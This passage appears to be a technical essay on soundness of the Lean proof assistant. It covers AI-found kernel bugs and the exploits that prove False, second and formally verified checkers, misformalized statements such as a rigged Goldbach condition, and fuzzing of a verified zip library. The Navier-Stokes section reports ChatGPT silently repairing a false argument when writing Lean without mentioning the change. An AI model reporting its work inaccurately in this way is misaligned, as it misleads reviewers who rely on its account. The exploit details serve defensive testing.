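De Moura's argument is stronger on soundness, since a restriction would close one route and leave the others open. Thomas's tests are useful if someone runs them, and people were bound to run them on a claimed disproof of Collatz. A false lemma deep in millions of lines of generated code would attract far less attention, and Thomas himself worries about a small exploit in a very large package.

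Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether the defences will hold. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof. A bug in Lean and a subtly wrong theorem statement would both count.

### Other kernel bugs found in 2026

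The Collatz bug was one of many bugs people found with AI that year. In March, a researcher using Claude found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and three in unofficial Lean checkers. On July 22, three days before Kumar published, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a hostile metaprogram could use the bug to prove anything, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not affected because it rechecks the proof in a separate process.

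After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness issue, and two as posing no known threat to soundness. Only one of the six affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel.

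That bug involved Lean's distinction between propositions and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, because all that matters is that the proposition is true. It must therefore not allow data to be read out of a proof. Otherwise, if one proof of a proposition contained the value "true" and another contained "false", reading the values from these equal proofs would give true = false.

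To enforce this rule, the kernel has to recognise propositions. Each type belongs to a numbered level, and propositions belong to level 0. The kernel checked for a literal 0, so it missed a type whose level was written `imax 1 0`, which evaluates to 0. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* uses this bug to prove `False` with no axioms, and Nanoda rejects the proof.

Two more soundness bugs followed in August. One came from the kernel's record of expressions it had already found to be equal. The kernel's comparison procedure can miss true equalities, so it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. The record grouped all three together, so the result of comparing a and c could depend on which comparisons came before.

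Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes how an exploit used those changing answers. When a user defines a type, the kernel generates a rule for reasoning about its values by induction. The exploit made one part of the rule expect four arguments while another part supplied three. Exporting the proof and replaying it through an affected version of Lean did not catch the exploit, because the kernel generated the same broken rule. An OpenAI agent built two exploits of this bug, and nanoda rejected both. Two smaller checkers on the Arena, rpylean and nyaya, accept the Arena's example.

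The other August bug let a false proof past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. To decide whether a type was a proposition, Lean's kernel simplified an expression for the type's level and checked whether the result was 0. Sometimes the simplification got stuck partway, and the kernel treated the type as not a proposition instead of reporting an error. A false proof could use this to read data that the kernel should have blocked. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) confirms that nanoda accepted the false proof, despite its perfect record on Selsam's first batch. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* shows that the current versions of both kernels reject a proof that exploits the same weakness.

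Some faults lay in software underneath the kernel. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object could overflow. Someone could have turned the resulting memory corruption into a proof of `False`. This fault did not affect Nanoda because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, also had bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean accept false results.

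Besides making individual repairs, Lean's developers changed the kernel to check the induction rules it generates instead of accepting them automatically. The public web version of Comparator runs nanoda by default, and the developers follow nanoda's updates daily. Even so, Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of AI and kernel bugs that "this is going to keep happening."

### Has a second kernel ever caught a false proof?

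Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on the proof assistant Isabelle for decades, drew a harsher lesson. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on July 30, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean stores complete proof terms partly so that other programs can check them, and these terms take up a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, both Lean's kernel and the independent checker accepted the false disproof.

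De Moura's postmortem, two days later, reads the incident the other way. He argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and he points to the further mistakes that nanoda caught. The known results look like this:

| False proof accepted by Lean's kernel | How it came to light | nanoda at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz disproof | Published as a result | A week-old version accepted it |
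| Exploits of bugs from Selsam's first search | Deliberate testing | Rejected |
| Two exploits of the record of equalities | Deliberate testing | Rejected |
| Exploit of the stuck simplification | Deliberate testing | Accepted |

Paulson's statement is no longer true if it covers testing, but his objection still holds for false proofs in circulation. Nanoda has rejected several false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, all of which became public after his post. The people who built those proofs already knew they were false, so the rejections showed that nanoda would have blocked them but did not alert anyone who believed a false result. The Collatz disproof is the only one of these proofs that anyone published as a mathematical result, and the version of nanoda that its readers first heard about had passed it.

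It is weaker as an argument against having a second kernel. A checker cannot catch false proofs that nobody has circulated, and the July bugs were hard to trigger by accident. De Moura says that the Collatz bug and the first OpenAI-assisted finds were reachable only through metaprogramming. Testing is a better guide to how nanoda would handle such a proof if one appeared. The results are good but may overstate its reliability, since a forger could try a proof on nanoda first.

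Running nanoda also takes fairly little time and memory. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that nanoda rechecks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 16 minutes using four threads and 5.9 GB of memory.

Paulson also complains that Lean's kernel has to do too much. In Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants, code outside the kernel builds recursive types and functions from a few basic axioms. A mistake in that code can make a construction fail but can't create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles recursive types itself, and both the Collatz bug and one of the bugs from Selsam's first search were in its code for nested types. De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. That is compatible with Paulson's point, since a kernel with more code has more room for such mistakes.

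Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone mainly concerned with soundness, though he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. His advice suits honest authors better than hostile ones. As Adams warned, a HOL Light script can overwrite the kernel, and a system that keeps no proof terms gives a separate program less to check afterwards. Breitner has started work on a compromise for Lean, a tool called lean-inductive-models that translates complicated type definitions into simpler ones. It caught both exploits of the record of equalities.

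Two kernels can disagree without either being unsound. While reviewing the Collatz fix, Arthur Adjedj pointed out a related kind of definition that the fix did not cover. Lean has rejected such definitions since version 4.33.1, but nanoda accepts the example in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*. Nobody has found a way to prove `False` from it, so the Arena counts either verdict as correct. Thomas notes that Lean has no complete mathematical description of its rules apart from what the kernel accepts. Without one, an expert has to investigate each disagreement.

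The Collatz bug was still affecting arguments about AI-written mathematics in November. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that some people take any paper with Lean code to be correct, while others cite the soundness bug and say the code shows very little. The post rejects both views and argues that Lean code is important evidence once someone has tested it properly. Three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

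## Proof checkers that are themselves verified

The kernel bugs of 2026 were programming mistakes. Adding more kernels only makes it less likely that a false proof passes all of them. A stricter remedy is to prove that a checker's algorithm has no such mistakes, as the developers of cake_lpr did for SAT proofs. Lean had no fully verified kernel until October 2026, when *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision.

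### What con-leche's proof says

The proof translates each Lean type into a set and each expression of that type into a member of the set. The type of yes/no values, for example, becomes a set with two members. In Lean a proposition is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with exactly one member, which fits Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal.

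According to con-leche's theorem, every environment the checker accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the whole collection of definitions, theorems and axioms in a development, and a model is a translation of it into sets. The model translates `False` to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to translate to a member of the empty set. No such member exists, so a checker that accepts only environments with models cannot accept a proof of `False`.

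The theorem covers every input, including exploits nobody has thought of. An omission like the one behind the false Collatz disproof would have made the theorem false, so Claude could not have completed a valid proof of it.

The theorem establishes soundness but not completeness, so con-leche may still reject some valid proofs.

### What the proof assumes

Con-leche's guarantee depends on four things.

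- The set theory is consistent. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a proof in Lean about Lean has to assume something extra. Carneiro (2024), in an early version of *Lean4Lean*, cites his own earlier consistency proof for Lean, which added very large infinite sets to the standard axioms of mathematics. Con-leche's proof follows the model he built there.
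- Lean's official kernel was right to accept the proof.
- The Lean compiler translated con-leche's source code correctly into a program that a processor can run.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and handles large numbers, works correctly.

Con-leche's proof relies on the official kernel, whose bugs were the reason for building con-leche. A kernel bug matters here only if the proof happens to exploit it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to, although DeepSeek-Prover V2 stumbled on one in 2025. Other programs can also check the proof. Lean Kernel Arena has a test named "con-leche", apparently an export of the project itself, and nanoda accepts it.

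The compiler and runtime are a more practical worry, because a fault there could affect any run of con-leche. The overflowing memory counter that Lean's developers fixed in the summer was one such fault. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the new program, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

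Running both programs protects against a fault in either language's compiler or runtime, since Lean and Rust are, in de Moura's view, very unlikely to have the same bug. It doesn't protect against an inconsistent set theory or a badly stated theorem, because con-ron's guarantee relies on con-leche's.

### Why Breitner stopped justifying every step

Breitner first tried a different design. At the end of July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step in set theory as it ran. If the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. If it worked out an expression's type, it had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. Each proof it accepted would then come with its own justification, though this would prove nothing about the checker in general.

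After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough for practical use. One reason was that it had to build and pass around all these statements about sets, some of which were very large.

The other reason was that the checker had to repeat work it would normally skip. Suppose it has to apply the function "add 1 to x" to 4 and replace the result with 4 + 1. An ordinary checker can already rely on the expression obeying Lean's typing rules, and can infer from those rules that the function accepts numbers. Breitner's checker had only the fact that the whole expression was a member of some set, which does not establish that its first part is a function, or that 4 is among the inputs the function accepts. It therefore had to work out the types of both parts again before each such replacement. Breitner calls this extra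 work the "certification tax".

He abandoned the program in August but kept one part of it, lean-inductive-models, the tool that rewrites complicated type definitions as simpler ones. It builds the simpler definitions from five basic types and proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the usual rules for the original type still hold. This helps anyone writing a verified checker, because nested types involve the most intricate bookkeeping in the kernel.

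Con-leche has one proof that covers every run, so it doesn't have to produce set-theoretic proofs as it works.

### lean4lean and Candle

Breitner had looked for a shortcut because lean4lean, the existing project to verify a Lean checker, was taking years. Mario Carneiro wrote that checker in Lean, and he reports in *Lean4Lean* (2026) that it can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. He had verified only parts of it by then, but the work had already uncovered one soundness bug.

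Carneiro argues for verification in the 2024 version. Lean 3 had no reported kernel soundness bugs. Lean 4 added features such as nested types and fast arithmetic for large numbers, which introduced some soundness bugs. He argues that ordinary tests are poor at finding such bugs, which usually occur in cases the developer never considered. He recommends independent reimplementation and formal verification as well.

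He planned to describe Lean's typing rules mathematically and prove that the checker follows them. While doing this, he found an error in his own earlier proof that an expression has only one type, apart from different ways of writing that type. Lean's consistency does not depend on this result, but the planned proof of lean4lean does, so he had to list it as a conjecture.

The Collatz bug also affected lean4lean, because its code for user-defined types is a port of the official kernel's. Carneiro's proof did not yet cover that code. De Moura says that finishing the proof for it would have exposed the bug. Without that proof, lean4lean was a weak check on the official kernel's handling of such types, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is not really an independent implementation.

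Because lean4lean closely resembles the kernel that most people use, a complete proof about it would also be evidence about that kernel's design. In October, de Moura expected the verification to take a few more months. By early December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, but Carneiro had not published it.

Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, has a broader guarantee than con-leche. Its developers wrote it in CakeML, the language cake_lpr is also written in, and proved in HOL4 that every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic. As with cake_lpr, the proof covers the machine code, but users still have to trust that HOL4 checked the proof correctly. Candle cannot check Lean proofs because Lean uses a different logic.

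### Speed and the Kernel Arena

Verification made the Imandra checker for neural networks hundreds or thousands of times slower than its C++ counterpart, but con-leche is faster than the unverified kernel it checks. In October, de Moura reported that con-leche checked Mathlib with 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel and finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner (2026) opened for discussion in *Lean Kernel Arena* in January, now compares 36 checkers. To make times comparable between computers, it counts instructions and converts them at a fixed rate of 6 billion per second. Late-November figures from Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* include these:

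| Checker | Language | Verified | Processor time on Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-ron | Rust | yes | 9.6 min |
| nanoda | Rust | no | 16.0 min |
| con-leche | Lean | yes | 17.0 min |
| Official kernel | C++ | no | 33.7 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | in part | 40.3 min |

The fastest checker, an unverified Rust program called nano-lean, takes 63 seconds.

The Lean Kernel Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. It has 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. Many of the invalid proofs exploit old bugs. In the Arena's *Test "level-imax-leq"*, a proof of `False` depends on a comparison between two of the numbered levels that Lean assigns to types. The comparison is false because it becomes 1 ≤ 0 when both of its variables are 0. Nanoda accepted this proof until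 its developer fixed the bug.

The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean now reject all 97 invalid proofs. Developers fix their checkers after seeing the tests, so this result is weaker than it seems. Con-leche and con-ron each rejected 94 and declined the other three because they don't support every feature of Lean. They also declined six valid tests. One was Cedar, a language for access rules that its developers verify with Lean.

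### Running several kernels with `lake check`

Users can run these kernels without setting up each one separately. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which exports a development and rechecks it with a separate copy of the official kernel inside a sandbox. Adding the `--paranoid` flag also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

The paranoid mode includes another build of the official kernel with stricter memory management. This build is designed to stop if something corrupts its memory, instead of continuing with a wrong answer. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree.

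### Rechecking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, have real part ½, except those at the negative even numbers. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe the result.

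Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the following checks that evening:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche, latest version | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| nanoda | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | accepted | not given |
| Official kernel, file by file | accepted | not given |
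| Official kernel, on the full export | still running | no verdict yet |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | declined | not given |

Lean4lean stopped at its default step limit on five of the files, which contained long calculations, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

The two shipped programs declined the proof because it uses a reflexive type, which they did not support. A value of a reflexive type can contain a function that produces more values of the same type. A tree with a separate branch for every whole number is one example. The newest con-leche could handle the type, but users had to build it from source, which took about two minutes.

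In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo separately compiled every file, listed the axioms, and ran the official kernel and nanoda. He found no errors, and the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then the official kernel, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the full export. The communities singled out con-leche and con-ron because their proofs also address the worry that Lean's logic itself is flawed. Another ordinary kernel could not settle that question because it would implement the same logic.

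None of these checks found a fault in the proof, so they don't show how a verified checker performs against a false proof of this size. They do make a hidden exploit much less plausible, because a false proof would have had to get past several unrelated programs, and also past con-leche and con-ron through something their theorems do not cover.

### Developments that are too large to recheck routinely

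A month before the Riemann proof, de Moura warned that external checking did not scale to the largest Lean developments. A project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion.

The Riemann proof showed that a large server can check 17 million lines in a single run. Its export was a 61.6 GB text file. Sutherland estimates that con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory to check it, and that Comparator's full procedure needs roughly 100 GB. If memory use grows in proportion to length, con-leche would need around 150 GB for 50 million lines. If export size grows in proportion too, the export of a billion-line library would be more than 3 TB.

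Routine use is harder still because authors change a growing library every day, and an external checker that starts from the beginning has to reread all of it after each change. De Moura says Lean needs a compact binary export format and external checkers that can recheck only what has changed. Lean's developers were still working on both in October.

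## Reviewing what was actually proved

Even a verified kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. That statement may not mean what people think, a mistake called misformalization. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on the Xena blog.

He writes a short Lean statement named after Fermat's Last Theorem. In words, it reads "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". It resembles the real theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. A correct version would require a, b and c to be positive.

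Anyone who tried to prove Buzzard's version would fail, and would probably find the mistake while working out why. But a proof that the statement is false takes about one line and would pass every mechanical check, so a careless reader could take it for a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mistake that makes a hard claim easy to prove is just as dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

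### A Goldbach proof that passed six kernel checks

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made a mistake of this kind on purpose. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. From 6 up, both primes have to be odd. Karazoupis changed only the final condition:

```
for every even n >= 6 there are odd primes p and q with

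intended:     p + q = n
submitted:    (p + q) - n = 0
```

The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The submitted condition therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n. The pair (3, 3) sums to 6, so it satisfies the condition for every even n from 6 up, and the proof can use it every time.

Karazoupis ran the proof through Comparator's public web version, and it passed all six kernel checks. The proof used no `sorry` and no added axioms, and it kept Lean's ordinary definitions of arithmetic and primes. The kernels correctly accepted it, because the submitted statement is true. Comparator also compares the submission with a challenge file, but this can't catch a mistake that both contain.

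Evaluating the pair at n = 20 exposed the problem, because it adds up to 6 instead of 20. Karazoupis then checked all 999,998 even numbers from 6 to two million in exact integer arithmetic. The pair had the right sum only for n = 6.

A reviewer should use such tests to check whether the submitted statement allows an answer that it should rule out. Checking whether the statement is true at n = 20 reveals nothing, because it is true there.

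Other features of Lean can mislead in the same way. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny proves "2 + 2 = 5" in a number system that contains only 0, where "2" and "5" are both names for 0. Another of Sonny's files defines "prime" without requiring the number to be at least 2, then proves that 1 is prime. Lean's own kernel and nanoda accept both files.

Lean also supplies default values where ordinary mathematics has none. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives essentially this example. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation can therefore set n = 0, define r = 1/(n + 1) = 1, and prove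 that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The proof is valid, although the textbook's r does not exist.

All of these examples are deliberate, so they show what can get through and not how often it happens.

### How much a reviewer has to read

In his post, Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. For many of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he sees no reason to expect failures.

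The most basic mismatch is a Lean file about a different theorem from the paper's main one. By Buzzard's count, 290 of OpenAI's results come with Lean code, and in around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in its own right. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume the code covered the conjecture.

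According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI said its models took an average of three hours per result. A referee can easily spend longer than that on one paper. In a discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow thought an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even with the author's help. He thought this check was more manageable for well-known open problems, though still not easy.

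Even a famous problem can need a long statement in Lean. Human experts check the definitions in Mathlib, which has more than 100,000 of them, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. If a theorem's statement uses only those definitions, a reviewer may have just a few lines to read. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

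The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom Math announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect what the theorem means, but they include the definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

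He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If someone had defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, as some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. This reasoning rules out a list that is too short, but somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to check that no definition is so loose that one entry covers every group, and that the definition of "simple" doesn't leave some groups out.

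Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until he had compiled it, which he did on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

### Ways to test a statement

To start a specification review, the reviewer reads the main theorem, then every definition it uses, then the definitions those use, stopping at ones that other people have already checked. The reviewer can ignore the proof, which is why the reading can shrink from 250,000 lines to 5,600. Lean can help by showing which type a number belongs to or which operation a plus sign stands for.

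A reviewer who only reads a statement can miss a mistake that looks normal, such as "(p + q) − n = 0", so it helps to test specific instances too. Sonny's faulty definition of "prime" gives the right answer for 2, 3, 5 and 7, but testing 1, which it should reject, would expose the fault. Edge cases such as zero, the empty set and the smallest allowed value are good tests because Lean's conventions differ most from ordinary usage there.

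A reviewer can also check a definition by trying to prove facts that should follow from it, since a proof can cover every case and tests cover only a finite number. With the faulty "prime", an attempt to prove that every prime is at least 2 would fail. In the discussion where Chow made his comment (Rute 2025, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*), Joseph Myers suggested that some definitions need more basic theorems to justify them before they go into Mathlib. He distinguished having enough theorems to be confident that a definition means what it should from having enough to use it conveniently in serious proofs. Google DeepMind was paying another participant, Yaël Dillies, to write such theorems for concepts that appear in many open problems, including planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines.

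A main theorem can be tested the same way, by using it. Anyone who tried to derive "20 is the sum of two odd primes" from Karazoupis's theorem would get two odd primes whose sum is at most 20, but could not show that the sum is exactly 20.

Another method is a second formalization, in which someone who hasn't seen the first version writes the statement again from the original text. The reviewers then try to prove in Lean that the two versions agree. Once both versions have been proved, showing that the full statements are equivalent is uninformative, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Lean would also accept a proof that Fermat's Last Theorem holds if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. Comparing definitions case by case is more informative, for example by trying to prove that a number is prime under one definition exactly when it is prime under the other. For Goldbach, the conditions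 p + q = n and (p + q) − n = 0 would have to agree for all p, q and n, but they disagree when p = 3, q = 3 and n = 20.

Two versions can still share a mistake if both authors misread the source in the same way or rely on the same faulty definition.

The review is also easier if it happens before anyone has a proof to defend. Rute wants challenge files for many open problems, so that everyone has one agreed statement to inspect and try to prove. The Riemann hypothesis effectively had such a statement already. In December 2025, eleven months before the proof, Elliot Glazer wrote that he thought its Lean statement had been thoroughly scrutinized.

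### Leaving the review to AI

If AI writes the proofs, it could also compare the formal statements with the originals. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations in 500,000 lines. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness to the textbooks.

Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues harshly criticized the parts they read. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta had claimed that 56% of the target statements were formalized, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book, the AI had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These reports cover individual books and don't give an error rate for the whole library. They are still strong evidence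 against relying on AI reviewers of that period, because every declaration had passed Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI can do this job perfectly. Their argument uses definitions like the one with x + y = n, but with more complicated equations in at least nine unknowns. To translate such a definition faithfully, the AI has to determine whether the number it describes exists. No program can do this for every equation, and neither could a machine able to solve the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can always answer.

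This rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every possible text, but a translator could still require a proof that the number exists and reject any definition that lacks one. It would then reject some legitimate definitions, which is inconvenient but safe. Human mathematicians have no general way to settle these equations either, and few textbooks depend on them. The everyday failures in Meta's library probably had much simpler causes.

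### The Navier-Stokes proof and its Lean version

The title of their paper refers to the equations for how fluids such as water flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

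Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that some steps differ. They describe two examples in detail.

The first is a step where the paper solves an equation for an unknown function, given another function F. Controlling m derivatives of the solution requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper, but m + 5 in Lean.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split F into waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the solution adds m powers of |k|, and solving the equation adds one more. The resulting bound is (1 + |k|)^−3, which has a finite sum over all two-dimensional frequencies. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative and sums a series with exponent 4 instead. The paper's step is short enough to check by hand, and it looks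 right. Lean's version is weaker, but F is smooth, so it has the extra derivative.

The second example comes from a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Both the paper and the Lean proof bound the effect of the pressure difference between the two solutions. The paper's bound depends on the size of the velocity difference, and Lean's also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that link pressure to velocity, while the Lean proof takes a longer route that needs only an easier version of that theorem. Neither bound is simply a weaker form of the other, because Lean's holds at every moment and the paper's at almost every moment.

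Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code does not show that the written proof is correct. In a toy example, they gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, although the polynomial is 1 there. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the written argument was still wrong. An AI that keeps revising until Lean accepts its proof will tend to repair errors without reporting them.

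None of this casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. Hales also counts forced Navier-Stokes blow-up among the formalized theorems. A reader who only wants to know whether such flows can blow up can rely on the Lean proof after reviewing its statement. Reusing the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in another paper requires checking the written argument, as with any other paper.

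It is unclear whether OpenAI has replied, but its description of the code is a partial answer. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing the "results" in its papers, which need not mean the same proofs. Mathematicians who formalize a theorem by hand also change the argument when a different one suits the library better. But Bastounis and colleagues are right that readers who trust the Lean file tend to trust the accompanying paper too.

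AI was also useful for finding the mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about discrepancies in each of the two passages, it produced each comparison in just over three minutes. They then had to check both versions themselves, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

Whether OpenAI solved the right problem is a separate dispute. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The loophole is presumably the outside force. The official problem accepts a breakdown with a smooth force, but many mathematicians mainly want to know what a fluid does without one. A Lean statement could match the official wording exactly and still leave that question open.

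### A verified compression program with two bugs

In software, a proof can be valid and correctly stated but cover less than users expect. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. Slides from Lean (2026) describe this as proving the code correct, and give a later form of the theorem in which the caller chooses the size limit.

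This guarantee is useful but narrow. It would also hold for a pair of programs that leave all data unchanged and compress nothing. It covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but a program that opens downloads has to handle files that someone else made, perhaps maliciously.

Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, tested lean-zip by running it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Gopinathan describes removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in altered files and check for crashes, which made more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

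The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, a remarkable result for this kind of software. They did find two bugs elsewhere.

The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file inside it, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash the program. The standard `unzip` tool checks for this. The archive reader had no specification and no theorem covered it, so the crash did not contradict anything that had been proved.

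The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too big for 64 bits and wraps round to 23. The program can then write far more than the 23 bytes reserved, overwriting other data in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and the same 156-byte archive could trigger it. A fix was pending when Gopinathan published the results.

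Readers on Hacker News objected to the post's title because both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered and every theorem was still true. Gopinathan replied that users run the whole program, and that someone whose money has been stolen through a flaw would not be consoled to learn that it was in the runtime. Both points are fair, since the theorems held but a user who heard "proved correct" and expected a program that could not crash had been misled.

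Another commenter showed how hard it is to specify everything users expect. Even for a program meant only to print "Hello, world!", a full specification would have to rule out printing anything else, holding on to system resources, installing hidden software and stealing passwords. People rarely think to list these until something goes wrong.

Earlier tests of verified software showed the same pattern. Gopinathan recalls 2011 work in which Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in the CompCert compiler's verified optimizer, but did find some in its unverified front end.

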